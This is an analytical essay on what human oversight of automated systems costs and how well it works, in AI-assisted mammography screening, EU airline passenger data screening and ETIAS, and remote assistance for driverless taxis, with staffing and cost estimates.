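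The result depends mostly on the price of a reading. Hill and Roadevin use £25.11, more than ten times Linköping's figure, and at that price the same programme would save almost €1 million a year. Their figure seems too high for the reading alone. A radiologist who earns the average salary they use, £113,962, and works 1,600 hours a year would take 21 minutes to earn £25.11. Hovda and colleagues found that Norwegian radiologists took 41 seconds per reading on average, excluding the few readings that lasted over ten minutes. Overheads and arbitration would explain only part of the difference. Lyth and colleagues suggest that a British reading costs about as much as an outsourced Swedish one, which is €4.80 and below the hypothetical programme's break-even price of about €7.50.

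Hovda and colleagues avoid the problem of prices by measuring time. Norway's breast radiologists fill the equivalent of 70.7 full-time posts, but reading screening mammograms takes up only 6.5 of them, or 9%. The rest goes to consensus meetings, recalled women, patients with symptoms and other work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free about 3.3 posts. Each recall takes about an hour, so on these figures the saving would disappear if using AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. In MASAI the rate rose by less than 0.2 percentage points, so this needn't happen, but a programme that sets its threshold badly could end up with more work than before.

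### After the first year

These services have used AI for several years, but the published results mostly cover their early use. Linköping and the Danish Capital Region both started in 2021, and the Danish comparison ends in October 2022. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that several Swedish regions have introduced AI-supported screening and that more are expected to follow.

The early results give some clues about how the workload changes. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region of Denmark* (Vejborg, 2026) describes two simulations that researchers ran on the screening examinations of 114,421 women before introducing AI. The service began cautiously, with one reader for scores up to 5, and raised the limit to 7 less than six months later. This change reduced the number of readings per woman, but it came after the programme had gathered evidence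 to support the first limit.

In MASAI, where the rule for dividing the reading stayed the same, practice did not reduce the number of readings further. The reduction was 44% both among the first 80,000 women and in the whole trial. Detection may have improved, since the increase in cancers found compared with double reading grew from 20% to 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more, though the change is small enough to be chance.

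Some costs recur whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Because a score of 10 no longer means quite the same thing, a programme has to recheck its triage rule after an update. Moving to a new site can have a similar effect. When researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, the scores differed enough from those in earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). This work belongs in F in the formula introduced at the start, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop after the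 first few years.

### Loss of skill as a delayed cost

Radiologists who read fewer images, or who always read them with AI help, may become worse at reading without it. This loss of skill would not appear in a programme's accounts until the software failed or made a mistake that a more practised reader would have caught. In MASAI, the software failed to score 368 examinations, or 0.7%.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that sometimes become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' unaided work before and after four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. The centres continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before,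 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If using AI caused the whole fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and it compared different patients before and after. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The centres were also busier afterwards, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total compared with 795, so doctors may have been more hurried.

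A further reason for doubt is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports strong evidence from randomised trials that AI helps in colonoscopy, so one would expect the rate with AI to have risen. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, but three months is a short time for that. A change in patients or working conditions seems at least as likely. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it does not reliably show how much that performance will fall.

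Mammography differs in ways that could lessen or worsen the problem. Radiologists in MASAI had to finish reading an image before turning on the AI's marks, which preserves some practice. But a radiologist who knows the score is low may search less carefully, and in single reading no second radiologist checks the image. If AI cleared the low-risk images, radiologists would see far fewer normal breasts, and trainees would have less chance to learn what normal looks like.

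*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. If the hypothetical screening programme randomly chose one woman in twenty for double reading without AI, the extra 2,300 readings would take about 80 hours and cost only €6,300 a year. The programme would also get a continuous comparison between the two methods, which the Danish service lacked. The women chosen might reasonably object if AI-supported screening does find more cancers. Having radiologists practise on old images with known outcomes would avoid that objection but add to their hours.

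### Clearing images with no human reader

PRAIM provides the strongest case for going further and leaving some examinations to AI alone. In its AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, the recall rate 15% lower, and the number of readings 57% lower. The time saved would have been smaller, at about 43%, because radiologists spent an average of only 39 seconds on a normal-tagged examination, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

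Finding those 20 cancers cost an estimated €49,000 each. Reading each normal-tagged examination twice, at 39 seconds per reading, takes about 3,360 hours. At Linköping's prices this comes to €265,000, and the 1,905 recalls add €706,000. Lyth and colleagues use a threshold of €50,000 for a year of life in good health, so by that standard the readings are worth paying for if finding each cancer at that stage gains the woman about one healthy year. That is plausible for some cancers and not for others. The calculation leaves out the anxiety of the almost 1,900 women whom radiologists recalled but who did not have cancer.

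The count of 20 cancers may be too low because it includes only those that radiologists noticed on images already tagged as normal, and the tag may have made them less careful. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the software and both radiologists missed, because PRAIM has not reported interval cancers. MASAI has reported them, but at least one radiologist read every image in that trial, so its reassuring result does not apply to images that no radiologist reads.

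Economic models give widely differing values for keeping the remaining human readers. Hill and Roadevin estimate that replacing both readers with AI would save £128 more per woman than replacing one, but would lead to 29 more deaths from breast cancer per 100,000 women. Keeping one reader would therefore cost about £440,000 per death avoided, or roughly £1.3 million per year of healthy life, far above the £20,000 they use as the NHS's limit. Lyth and colleagues considered a slightly different design, in which AI alone clears mammograms scored 1 to 7 and one radiologist reads the rest. Compared with Linköping's present arrangement, this design saves about €30,000 in screening costs per 1,000 women over their lifetimes and loses 5.6 years of healthy life. On those figures, keeping the extra readings costs only about €5,300 per year of healthy life, which is very good value.

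Both models take the accuracy of reduced human reading from ScreenTrustCAD. They disagree mainly because Hill and Roadevin assume an expensive reading and a tiny health benefit, while Lyth and colleagues assume a cheap reading and a large benefit. Both sets of assumptions look doubtful for the reasons above, and the truth probably lies between them. A third model, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (2026), found that AI alone would miss fewer cancers than double reading but raise total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, partly because false positives would send healthy women for tests.

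Average accuracy does not capture the risk of a faulty update or a badly set threshold, which would affect every image until someone noticed. Radiologists' errors are more contained, because two readers make partly different mistakes and a tired one affects a single session. If no radiologist reads the images the AI clears, the first sign of a fault might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A programme could reduce this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared images, but with about one detectable cancer in 7,700 such images, the sample would have to be very large to reveal a small change. Monitoring the distribution of the AI's scores would be faster and cheaper, although it would show only that something had changed.

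The law may not rule out letting AI read low-risk mammograms alone. Hovda and colleagues treated replacing one radiologist as the largest reduction in human reading currently possible, given European guidelines on double reading and their understanding that the AI Act requires human oversight of such decisions. They add that oversight still needs to be defined and might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. That seems right, because Article 14 does not generally require a person to check each output. The Act's duties for medical devices also do not start until August 2028. The GDPR could be the greater obstacle, because an all-clear that no person has considered looks like a solely automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, with narrower exceptions for health data.

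Health services have so far had a person read every image. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that in Copenhagen at least one experienced radiologist assesses each examination and radiologists always make the final decision. Expert opinion mostly supports this. In July 2026 an expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, backed a role for AI-supported reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published two months later, concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

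The United Kingdom is funding more research before it decides. Its £11 million EDITH trial, which will cover almost 700,000 women at 30 sites, tests whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). A good result would support halving the number of initial readings done by people, but it would not show what happens to women whose images no person reads.

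## Airline passenger screening: a person checks every match

Software clears most airline passengers entering or leaving the European Union without anyone looking at their data, which breast screening programmes have so far declined to do with low-risk mammograms. When the software flags a passenger, the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires a person to check the match before the authorities act on it. The EU adopted the directive in 2016, and countries had to write it into national law by May 2018, so there is now some evidence about what these checks cost.

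Much of the matching follows rules that people wrote, such as checking whether a name is on a list of wanted people. Airline passenger screening is therefore evidence about the cost of reviewing a computer's output, but not about the accuracy of AI.

### From a booking to a police check

A passenger name record contains the information an airline collects when someone books a flight, such as the itinerary, contact details, payment method, seat and baggage. Airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in the country of arrival or departure. Every EU country except Denmark takes part. In a 2020 review of the Directive, the European Commission said the data arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives the authorities time to prepare an arrest, for example.

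The unit's software checks the passenger against databases of wanted people and stolen documents, including the Schengen Information System (SIS), which police and border guards across Europe share. It also applies "pre-determined criteria", which are search rules based on past investigations and intelligence. A rule might pick out passengers who paid cash at the last minute for a route that drug traffickers often use, or whose luggage does not suit the length of their stay. In one case, a rule written after the arrest of several smugglers led police to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

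A member of the unit's staff then confirms or discards each match. The Directive does not require a second person to check it, whereas the AI Act does for biometric matches. The unit passes confirmed matches to the police, customs or another authority, which decides whether to act.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is a gate. If nobody reviews a match, the police receive nothing and the passenger travels as usual. A backlog therefore spares innocent travellers but may let a wanted person through. The reviewer also sees only the passengers the software has flagged, so review can remove false alarms but cannot find a smuggler whose booking matches none of the rules.

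### Four in five matches discarded

According to the Commission's review, in 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected, and the units passed 0.11% on to other authorities. For 2018, the Commission put automated matches at 0.25% and matches confirmed after individual review at 0.04%. The 0.11% and 0.04% both describe what remained after staff review, though confirming a match is not quite the same as passing it on.

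The Commission did not publish the total number of passengers behind these percentages. The table applies them to 500 million, a round number chosen to show the scale.

| | 2018 rates | 2019 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Remaining after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flagged passengers discarded | 84% | 81% |
| Flagged, per 500 million passengers | 1,250,000 | 2,950,000 |
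| Remaining, per 500 million passengers | 200,000 | 550,000 |
| Discarded, per 500 million passengers | 1,050,000 | 2,400,000 |

At the 2019 rates, staff would have to review matches for about 8,100 passengers a day and would discard those for about 6,600. A rate of 0.59% therefore creates a lot of work, even though the Commission is right that the low percentages show the system leaves most travellers alone.

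Reviewers reject four matches in five, so they are clearly not approving everything the software produces. But not all the rejected matches were false. Some concerned an innocent person with the same name as a suspect. Others correctly identified someone under an alert, but for an offence outside the Directive, which covers only terrorism and serious crime. One country reported that it had to discard a large majority of matches because the bookings contained too little information to confirm who the passengers were. If any of these passengers were wanted, discarding the match was a mistake, but the statistics do not distinguish it from a correctly dismissed false alarm.

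The figures don't show how many of the confirmed matches were right. In some countries, the authorities that received the matches gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality and data protection. Many investigations also take a long time to finish. Without feedback, a unit cannot calculate how often its reviewers are wrong or learn which search rules waste the reviewers' time.

Between 2018 and 2019, the share of passengers whom staff had to review more than doubled, while the share they discarded hardly changed. But the units were still connecting airlines, and some had barely started using search rules, so the rise may reflect systems coming into full use. The Commission also warned that countries' statistics were "not fully standardised". Two early years of uneven data can't establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that experience alone reduces the review workload.

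### Better data, fewer reviews

Many unnecessary reviews happen because the booking lacks a date of birth. Suppose a passenger shares a common name with ten people on a watch list. If the booking contains only the name, the software flags the passenger and someone has to investigate. If it also contains a date of birth, and birth dates are spread over 50 years, an innocent passenger has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of matching one of the ten.

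Airlines flying into the EU from outside normally have to collect this information from passports. At the time of the Commission's review, airlines generally did not have to collect it on flights within the EU, although almost every participating country had decided to collect booking data from those flights too. Some airlines asked for more details anyway and charged passengers for mistakes, and national authorities found those airlines' data far more reliable.

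If complete birth dates prevented half of the 2.4 million discarded matches, staff would have 1.75 million passengers to review instead of 2.95 million. The share they discard, the override rate, would fall from 81% to 69% because the software had stopped sending them the easiest cases to reject. A manager who looked only at this rate might think the reviewers had become less critical.

Some countries have also reduced the work by not comparing bookings with the SIS at all, and others by searching only certain kinds of alert, such as those for people wanted for arrest. The Commission notes that both approaches can miss relevant information. A third group searches every kind of alert and has staff remove matches outside the Directive's scope, which takes more time and may not be lawful. Discarding these matches may also conflict with police officers' usual duty to act when they come across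 an offence.

### What a small percentage costs

The Commission's review lists EU funding totalling roughly €115 million, most of it for setting the systems up: €70 million added to the 2017 budget, about €37 million in earlier grants, and €8.4 million for four joint projects on training and data exchange. This excludes whatever the countries spent themselves. The review does not give staff numbers or yearly budgets for the national units, and none of the funding figures shows the yearly cost of reviewing matches.

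The cost of the reviews depends mainly on how long each takes, which the Commission did not report. The next table uses the 2.95 million reviews from the example above, €40 an hour and 1,600 working hours a year.

| Time per review | Full-time reviewers | Yearly cost | Cost per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 61 | €3.9 million | 0.8 cents |
| 5 minutes | 154 | €9.8 million | 2.0 cents |
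| 15 minutes | 461 | €29.5 million | 5.9 cents |

Human review costs very little per passenger because the software clears nearly everyone, but checking all the matches could still take hundreds of staff. If a review takes five minutes, it costs €3.33. Staff review more than five matches for each one they pass on, so each match passed on costs about €18.

These reviews probably save money. Without them, the units would send the police all 2.95 million matches instead of 550,000. If an officer spent 15 minutes on each of the 2.4 million extra matches, that would cost €24 million, compared with €9.8 million for five-minute reviews. The police would also stop many more innocent travellers.

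Small countries would pay more per match if they kept a desk staffed at all hours, which costs about €350,000 a year, as in the Uber example. A country with five million passengers would review 29,500 of them, which takes about 2,500 of the desk's 8,760 hours, and each review would cost almost €12. The cost per review falls as traffic grows, until the desk is fully occupied at about 18 million passengers a year. After that, the country needs more reviewers, and the total cost rises roughly in line with traffic unless the flagging rate falls.

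Besides reviewing matches, the units answer requests from police forces and from each other. All of them told the Commission that requests from their own authorities had grown significantly within a short time. Some practitioners feared an excessive workload and longer delays, particularly from broad requests sent to many units at once, since staff have to read even those they refuse. The units also have fixed costs, such as data protection officers who check their work and logs they must keep for five years.

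### What the Court of Justice required

In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group. Several of the ruling's requirements affect how much work reviewers have and how they do it.

The Court held that countries must give reviewers clear and precise rules. Each unit needs objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the automated processing does not discriminate. Staff must document their reviews so that others can check whether the reviews were lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

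For a match on a name, a unit might require staff to compare the date of birth, nationality and passport number, and to discard the match if two of them differ. If a search rule flags a passenger for paying cash for a last-minute ticket, confirming the payment is not enough, because paying that way is legal. The reviewer has to look for further reasons to suspect a crime, which probably takes longer.

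The Court also restricted the use of AI. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, quotes its finding that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". The Court added that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, in which case a passenger could not effectively challenge the result in court.

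This opacity would also be a problem for the reviewer. When a written rule flags a passenger, the reviewer can see which conditions the booking met and check each one. If a model supplied only a risk score, the reviewer would have to work out what might be suspicious. The Court's wording leaves some doubt about a model that engineers train in advance and then freeze, since it would not change its own criteria. But if nobody could explain its matches, the objection about legal remedies would still apply.

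Other parts of the ruling should reduce the number of matches. According to IEU Monitoring's summary, units may search only databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that countries may process booking data from all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. Otherwise, they must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. Some authorities had told the Commission that flights within the EU could produce more matches than flights to and from non-EU countries. Bookings for flights within the EU are also the most likely to lack a date of birth, so covering fewer of these flights should reduce the caseload by a larger share than it reduces passenger numbers.

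The ruling could therefore raise the cost of each review without raising the total cost. If stricter criteria and record-keeping increased the time per review from five minutes to eight, the cost for 500 million passengers would rise from €9.8 million to €15.7 million. If the units then covered only 300 million passengers, the cost would fall to €9.4 million, even at the same flagging rate.

The Commission's figures predate the ruling, so they can't show its effect. The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, noted in a letter that the Commission had called the Directive's first two years positive overall and proposed no amendments. In March 2025, almost three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board (2025) adopted a statement on how countries should apply it.

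### ETIAS: travellers who wait for a reviewer

The EU plans a similar division of work for the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). People from 59 countries who don't need a visa will have to apply for authorisation before a short stay in any of 30 European countries. *ETIAS/EES*, by the EU's border agency Frontex, explains that software will compare each application with several EU databases. Frontex expects the system to approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes and staff to review the other 3%.

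Those applications will go first to a central unit at Frontex, which will work around the clock, and then to a national unit for the final decision. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* says the software will also check applicants against a watchlist and apply risk indicators that Frontex defines. The system can approve applications automatically, but a person has to decide before it refuses anyone because of a match.

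An ETIAS applicant whose case is waiting for a reviewer has no authorisation, so the airline must refuse boarding, whereas an unreviewed PNR match does not stop the passenger from flying. Travellers will therefore notice quickly if the ETIAS units have too few staff.

Frontex's description gives no staff numbers, but a hypothetical 30 million applications a year would produce 900,000 manual reviews. If each review took 20 minutes across both units, the work would occupy about 188 full-time staff and cost €12 million a year, or 40 cents per application. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* gives the application fee as €20, while Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, gives it as €7. Either fee would cover the reviews many times over, so finding and training enough reviewers is likely to be harder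 than paying for them.

The 3% is still a forecast because ETIAS has not launched. Frontex's page lists a start in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. By October there was no new date, and Corry considered a start before 2027 unlikely. The EU first wants its new biometric border database, the Entry/Exit System, to be stable. It went live in April 2026 and has had software problems and long queues.

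ETIAS applicants will supply their date of birth and passport details, so reviewers should see fewer matches caused by shared names than PNR units do. The effect of the risk indicators is harder to predict. With 30 million applications a year, sending each additional 1% to staff would add 300,000 reviews and require about 63 more people.

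## Driverless taxis: remote staff and the number of vehicles each supports

Driverless taxis can need human help more urgently than ETIAS applications do, because a taxi waiting for help may be standing in a traffic lane. Companies testing these taxis began with a safety driver in every car. Some now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, while remote staff answer requests from the cars' software. Driverless taxis seem to be the clearest example of human oversight getting cheaper, since one remote worker can support many cars, but the saving is hard to measure because the published ratios differ in which workers and cars they include.

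### From the driver's seat to a distant desk

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for testing autonomous cars with a driver on board in 2014 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). From April 2018, a "remote operator" outside the car could replace that driver (law firm Jones Day, *California Approves Regulations for Driverless Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Safety drivers are still common in testing. In June 2026, 36 companies had a California permit to test with a driver and six had a permit to test without one.

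In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Their replies, including one from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, describe a similar process. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote assistant, often after stopping the vehicle. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path. The software then checks whether the advice is safe to follow and may reject it. At Waymo, the largest American operator, the exchange usually takes seconds, and the software resolves most requests before anyone answers.

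Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so they provide a weaker form of on-the-loop oversight than a person monitoring a dashboard does. The software can also override the assistants, which reverses the usual roles.

Remote assistants are too slow to prevent most collisions. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi dragged her 20 feet underneath it while pulling over. Cruise had staff watching its fleet around the clock from a control room in Arizona, but by the time a three-second video reached their screens, the car had misclassified the collision and started to pull over, according to Fortune (2024).

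### Who counts as remote staff

Four kinds of work often appear under one label.

| Work | What the person does | Cars handled |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance | One at a time |
| Remote assistance | Gives information or advice while the software drives | Many in turn, for seconds each |
| Roadside help | Goes to the car to move or recover it | One at a time, plus travel |
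| Customer support | Talks to passengers | One call at a time |

Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but have done so only in training. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. These operators also talk to passengers who ask for help, so Tesla's ratio of vehicles to operators would partly reflect customer support.

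The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7* uses the term "remote operations support" for an even wider group that includes dispatchers. A company that counted this whole group would appear to need far more people than one that counted only assistants.

These categories leave out the depot workers who clean and charge the cars, because their work is a cost of running robotaxis but not of overseeing them. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed one of these workers about what passengers leave on the back seat. A human taxi driver might do some of this work between fares, so removing the driver creates some jobs as well as eliminating one.

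### The legal duties

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for cars that drive themselves in approved areas. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the car and to approve a manoeuvre that it proposes when it cannot continue alone. If the car brings itself to a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The Act does not require constant monitoring or set a number of cars per supervisor. A 2022 regulation generally required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, which raises the hourly cost.

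In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licensing scheme for operators of journeys on which nobody in the car is responsible for driving. The operator must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The EU AI Act affects vehicles mainly through vehicle law. EU institutions must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new vehicle rules, but Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to cars that need approval under the EU's vehicle safety rules.

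California's rules of April 2026 distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants and require training and a driving licence for both. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can employ assistants abroad. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the car's situation. They have two minutes from an emergency official's message to direct their cars to leave an area. These duties require a minimum number of staff, even if an operator's cars rarely need help. For example, a company with five cars on the road and one person on duty at €40 an hour pays €8 per vehicle-hour.

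A draft of the rules would have required manufacturers to assess the maximum number of vehicles each remote worker could support and describe it to the DMV, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The State Assembly's summary of the final rules mentions no fixed ratio. Companies must now report "immobilisations", but only those in which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. They do not have to report a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until an assistant suggests a way round, so the reports will show little about how often cars need advice.

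### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

After the accident, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Staff intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to the passage quoted by Nexa (2023), an Italian internet research centre.

According to Gizmodo, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, largely confirmed the report in an internet forum post. Vogt wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average, and Cruise said this happened once every four to five miles. At 15 mph, those figures imply sessions of roughly 20 to 45 seconds. Cruise also said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

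A company can have one remote assistant on duty for every 15 cars and still have 1.5 workers per car. Staffing one desk at all hours takes about 5.5 full-time employees, each working 1,600 hours a year. If each desk covers 15 to 20 cars, the company needs about 0.3 remote assistants on its payroll per car. If the figure of 1.5 included everyone on the payroll, about 1.2 workers per car were doing other work. DSHR's Blog (2023) asked what these workers were doing and pointed out that the cars need refuelling, among other things.

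The company's figure must refer to assistants on duty. If it included all assistants on the payroll, each one on duty would have covered at least 80 cars. Cars needed help at least 2% of the time, so each assistant would have had an average of at least 1.6 requests at once, and the queue would never have cleared.

Vogt saw little financial benefit in reducing the need for help much further. Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part* reports that he replied "Why?" when asked whether Cruise could ever remove remote oversight. Cruise lost its permit after the accident, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service, so Cruise never had the chance to show how its ratio of remote staff to vehicles would change.

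### The figures from 2026

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The 70 include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

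| Figure | Workers counted | Cars counted | Cars per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, press report, 2023 | Operations staff | Cars in the fleet | 0.7 |
| Cruise, company, 2023 | Assistants on duty | Driverless cars, probably those in service | 15–20 |
| Waymo, 2026 | Assistants on duty, including response team | Whole fleet | 43 |
| China, former rule | Remote safety operators | Cars on the road | 3 |

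The Chinese ratio comes from Human Progress (2026), which also notes that regulators have since relaxed it. A rule change can therefore immediately improve a company's ratio without any change to its cars.

Waymo's ratio overstates how many moving cars each agent supports, because many of the 3,000 cars are charging, being cleaned or waiting for a fare. The fleet drives about four million miles a week. At an average of 15 mph, about 1,590 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. The figure would be 28 at 12 mph and 17 at 20 mph. On this measure, Waymo's ratio is only slightly better than Cruise's in 2023, and may be no better. However, Waymo's staff count may be broader because it includes the response team.

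The cars probably do handle the vast majority of situations alone, as Human Progress infers from the 70 agents, but the number of agents is weak evidence of how often the cars send requests for help. Waymo pays for about 10.6 seconds of agents' time per mile. If agents were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, they could answer one every 5.7 miles, which is close to Cruise's rate.

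None of the seven companies disclosed how often their remote staff help vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Cruise was more open in 2023 than any of them. Waymo told Markey in a letter that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gave no numbers and treats both the request rate and the ratio of operators to vehicles as trade secrets.

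Motional's letter contains the most specific evidence of technical progress. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, after the company improved lane changes and other ways of avoiding them. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, total requests would have fallen by 89%. But these figures are shares, so the number of other requests may have grown. Motional's cars also typically still have a person on board.

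### Staffing a desk day and night

The number of people a company must employ per desk depends on its shifts. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts and alternate between three and four days a week, so four people can cover one desk. Tesla's staff work at most five days in a row, with about 7.5 hours of active work per shift. At five shifts a week, each desk needs 4.5 people. Holidays, sickness and training bring the number closer to the 5.5 used here.

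Breaks also add to the cost. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch. Each 7.75-hour shift includes just under seven hours of active work, so an hour of cover costs 12% more than the hourly pay. The breaks provide some protection against careless answers from tired assistants.

The next table compares having a safety driver in each car with Cruise's better ratio of remote staff to vehicles and Waymo's published one. It assumes round-the-clock service and €40 an hour for all staff, including safety drivers.

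| Arrangement | Staff on duty per 100 cars | Employees per 100 cars | Cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in each car | 100 | 548 | €40.00 |
| One assistant per 20 cars | 5 | 27 | €2.00 |
| One assistant per 43 cars | 2.3 | 13 | €0.93 |

At these rates, staffing Waymo's 70 desks would take about 380 employees and cost €24.5 million a year, or €1.18 per trip at 400,000 trips a week. Replacing safety drivers with remote assistants cuts the cost of oversight by at least 95%. Going from 20 to 43 cars per assistant saves just over €1 more per vehicle-hour.

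### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

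The State Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although the same car could have stopped several times. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

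Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems fair, but the two are hard to separate, because the software's requests for confirmation were harmless when a few traffic lights failed and overwhelmed the staff when hundreds did.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 1,000 cars are in service and each needs an assistant for 30 seconds after every 30 minutes of driving. On average, about 16 assistants are busy. An assistant who never paused could support 61 cars, which is the upper limit for this fleet, however well the company organises its shifts.

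The company needs spare staff because requests arrive at random. A common rule of thumb for call centres is to take the average number of busy staff and add twice its square root. For 1,000 cars, that gives about 25 assistants, or one per 40 cars. For 10,000 cars, it gives about 190, or one per 53. A company can therefore support more cars per assistant by growing, but it can't exceed 61 unless its cars need less help or its assistants answer faster.

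In a power cut, many cars need help at once. The 25 assistants can answer at most 3,000 requests an hour. If each of the 1,000 cars needs help after every five minutes of driving, the queue grows until about 250 cars are driving, 25 are receiving help and 725 are waiting, for more than 14 minutes each.

To keep up, the company would need about 91 assistants. Having them on duty at all times would raise the cost from €1.00 to €3.64 per vehicle-hour, or by €23 million a year for the whole fleet. This may be too much to pay for a few days of peak demand, so companies look for other ways to handle it. A large operator can share assistants between cities, since a power cut in San Francisco does not affect cars in Phoenix. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it will take vehicles out of service if its assistants become too busy. Waymo has changed its software, trained more people for its emergency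 line and begun to prioritise urgent problems.

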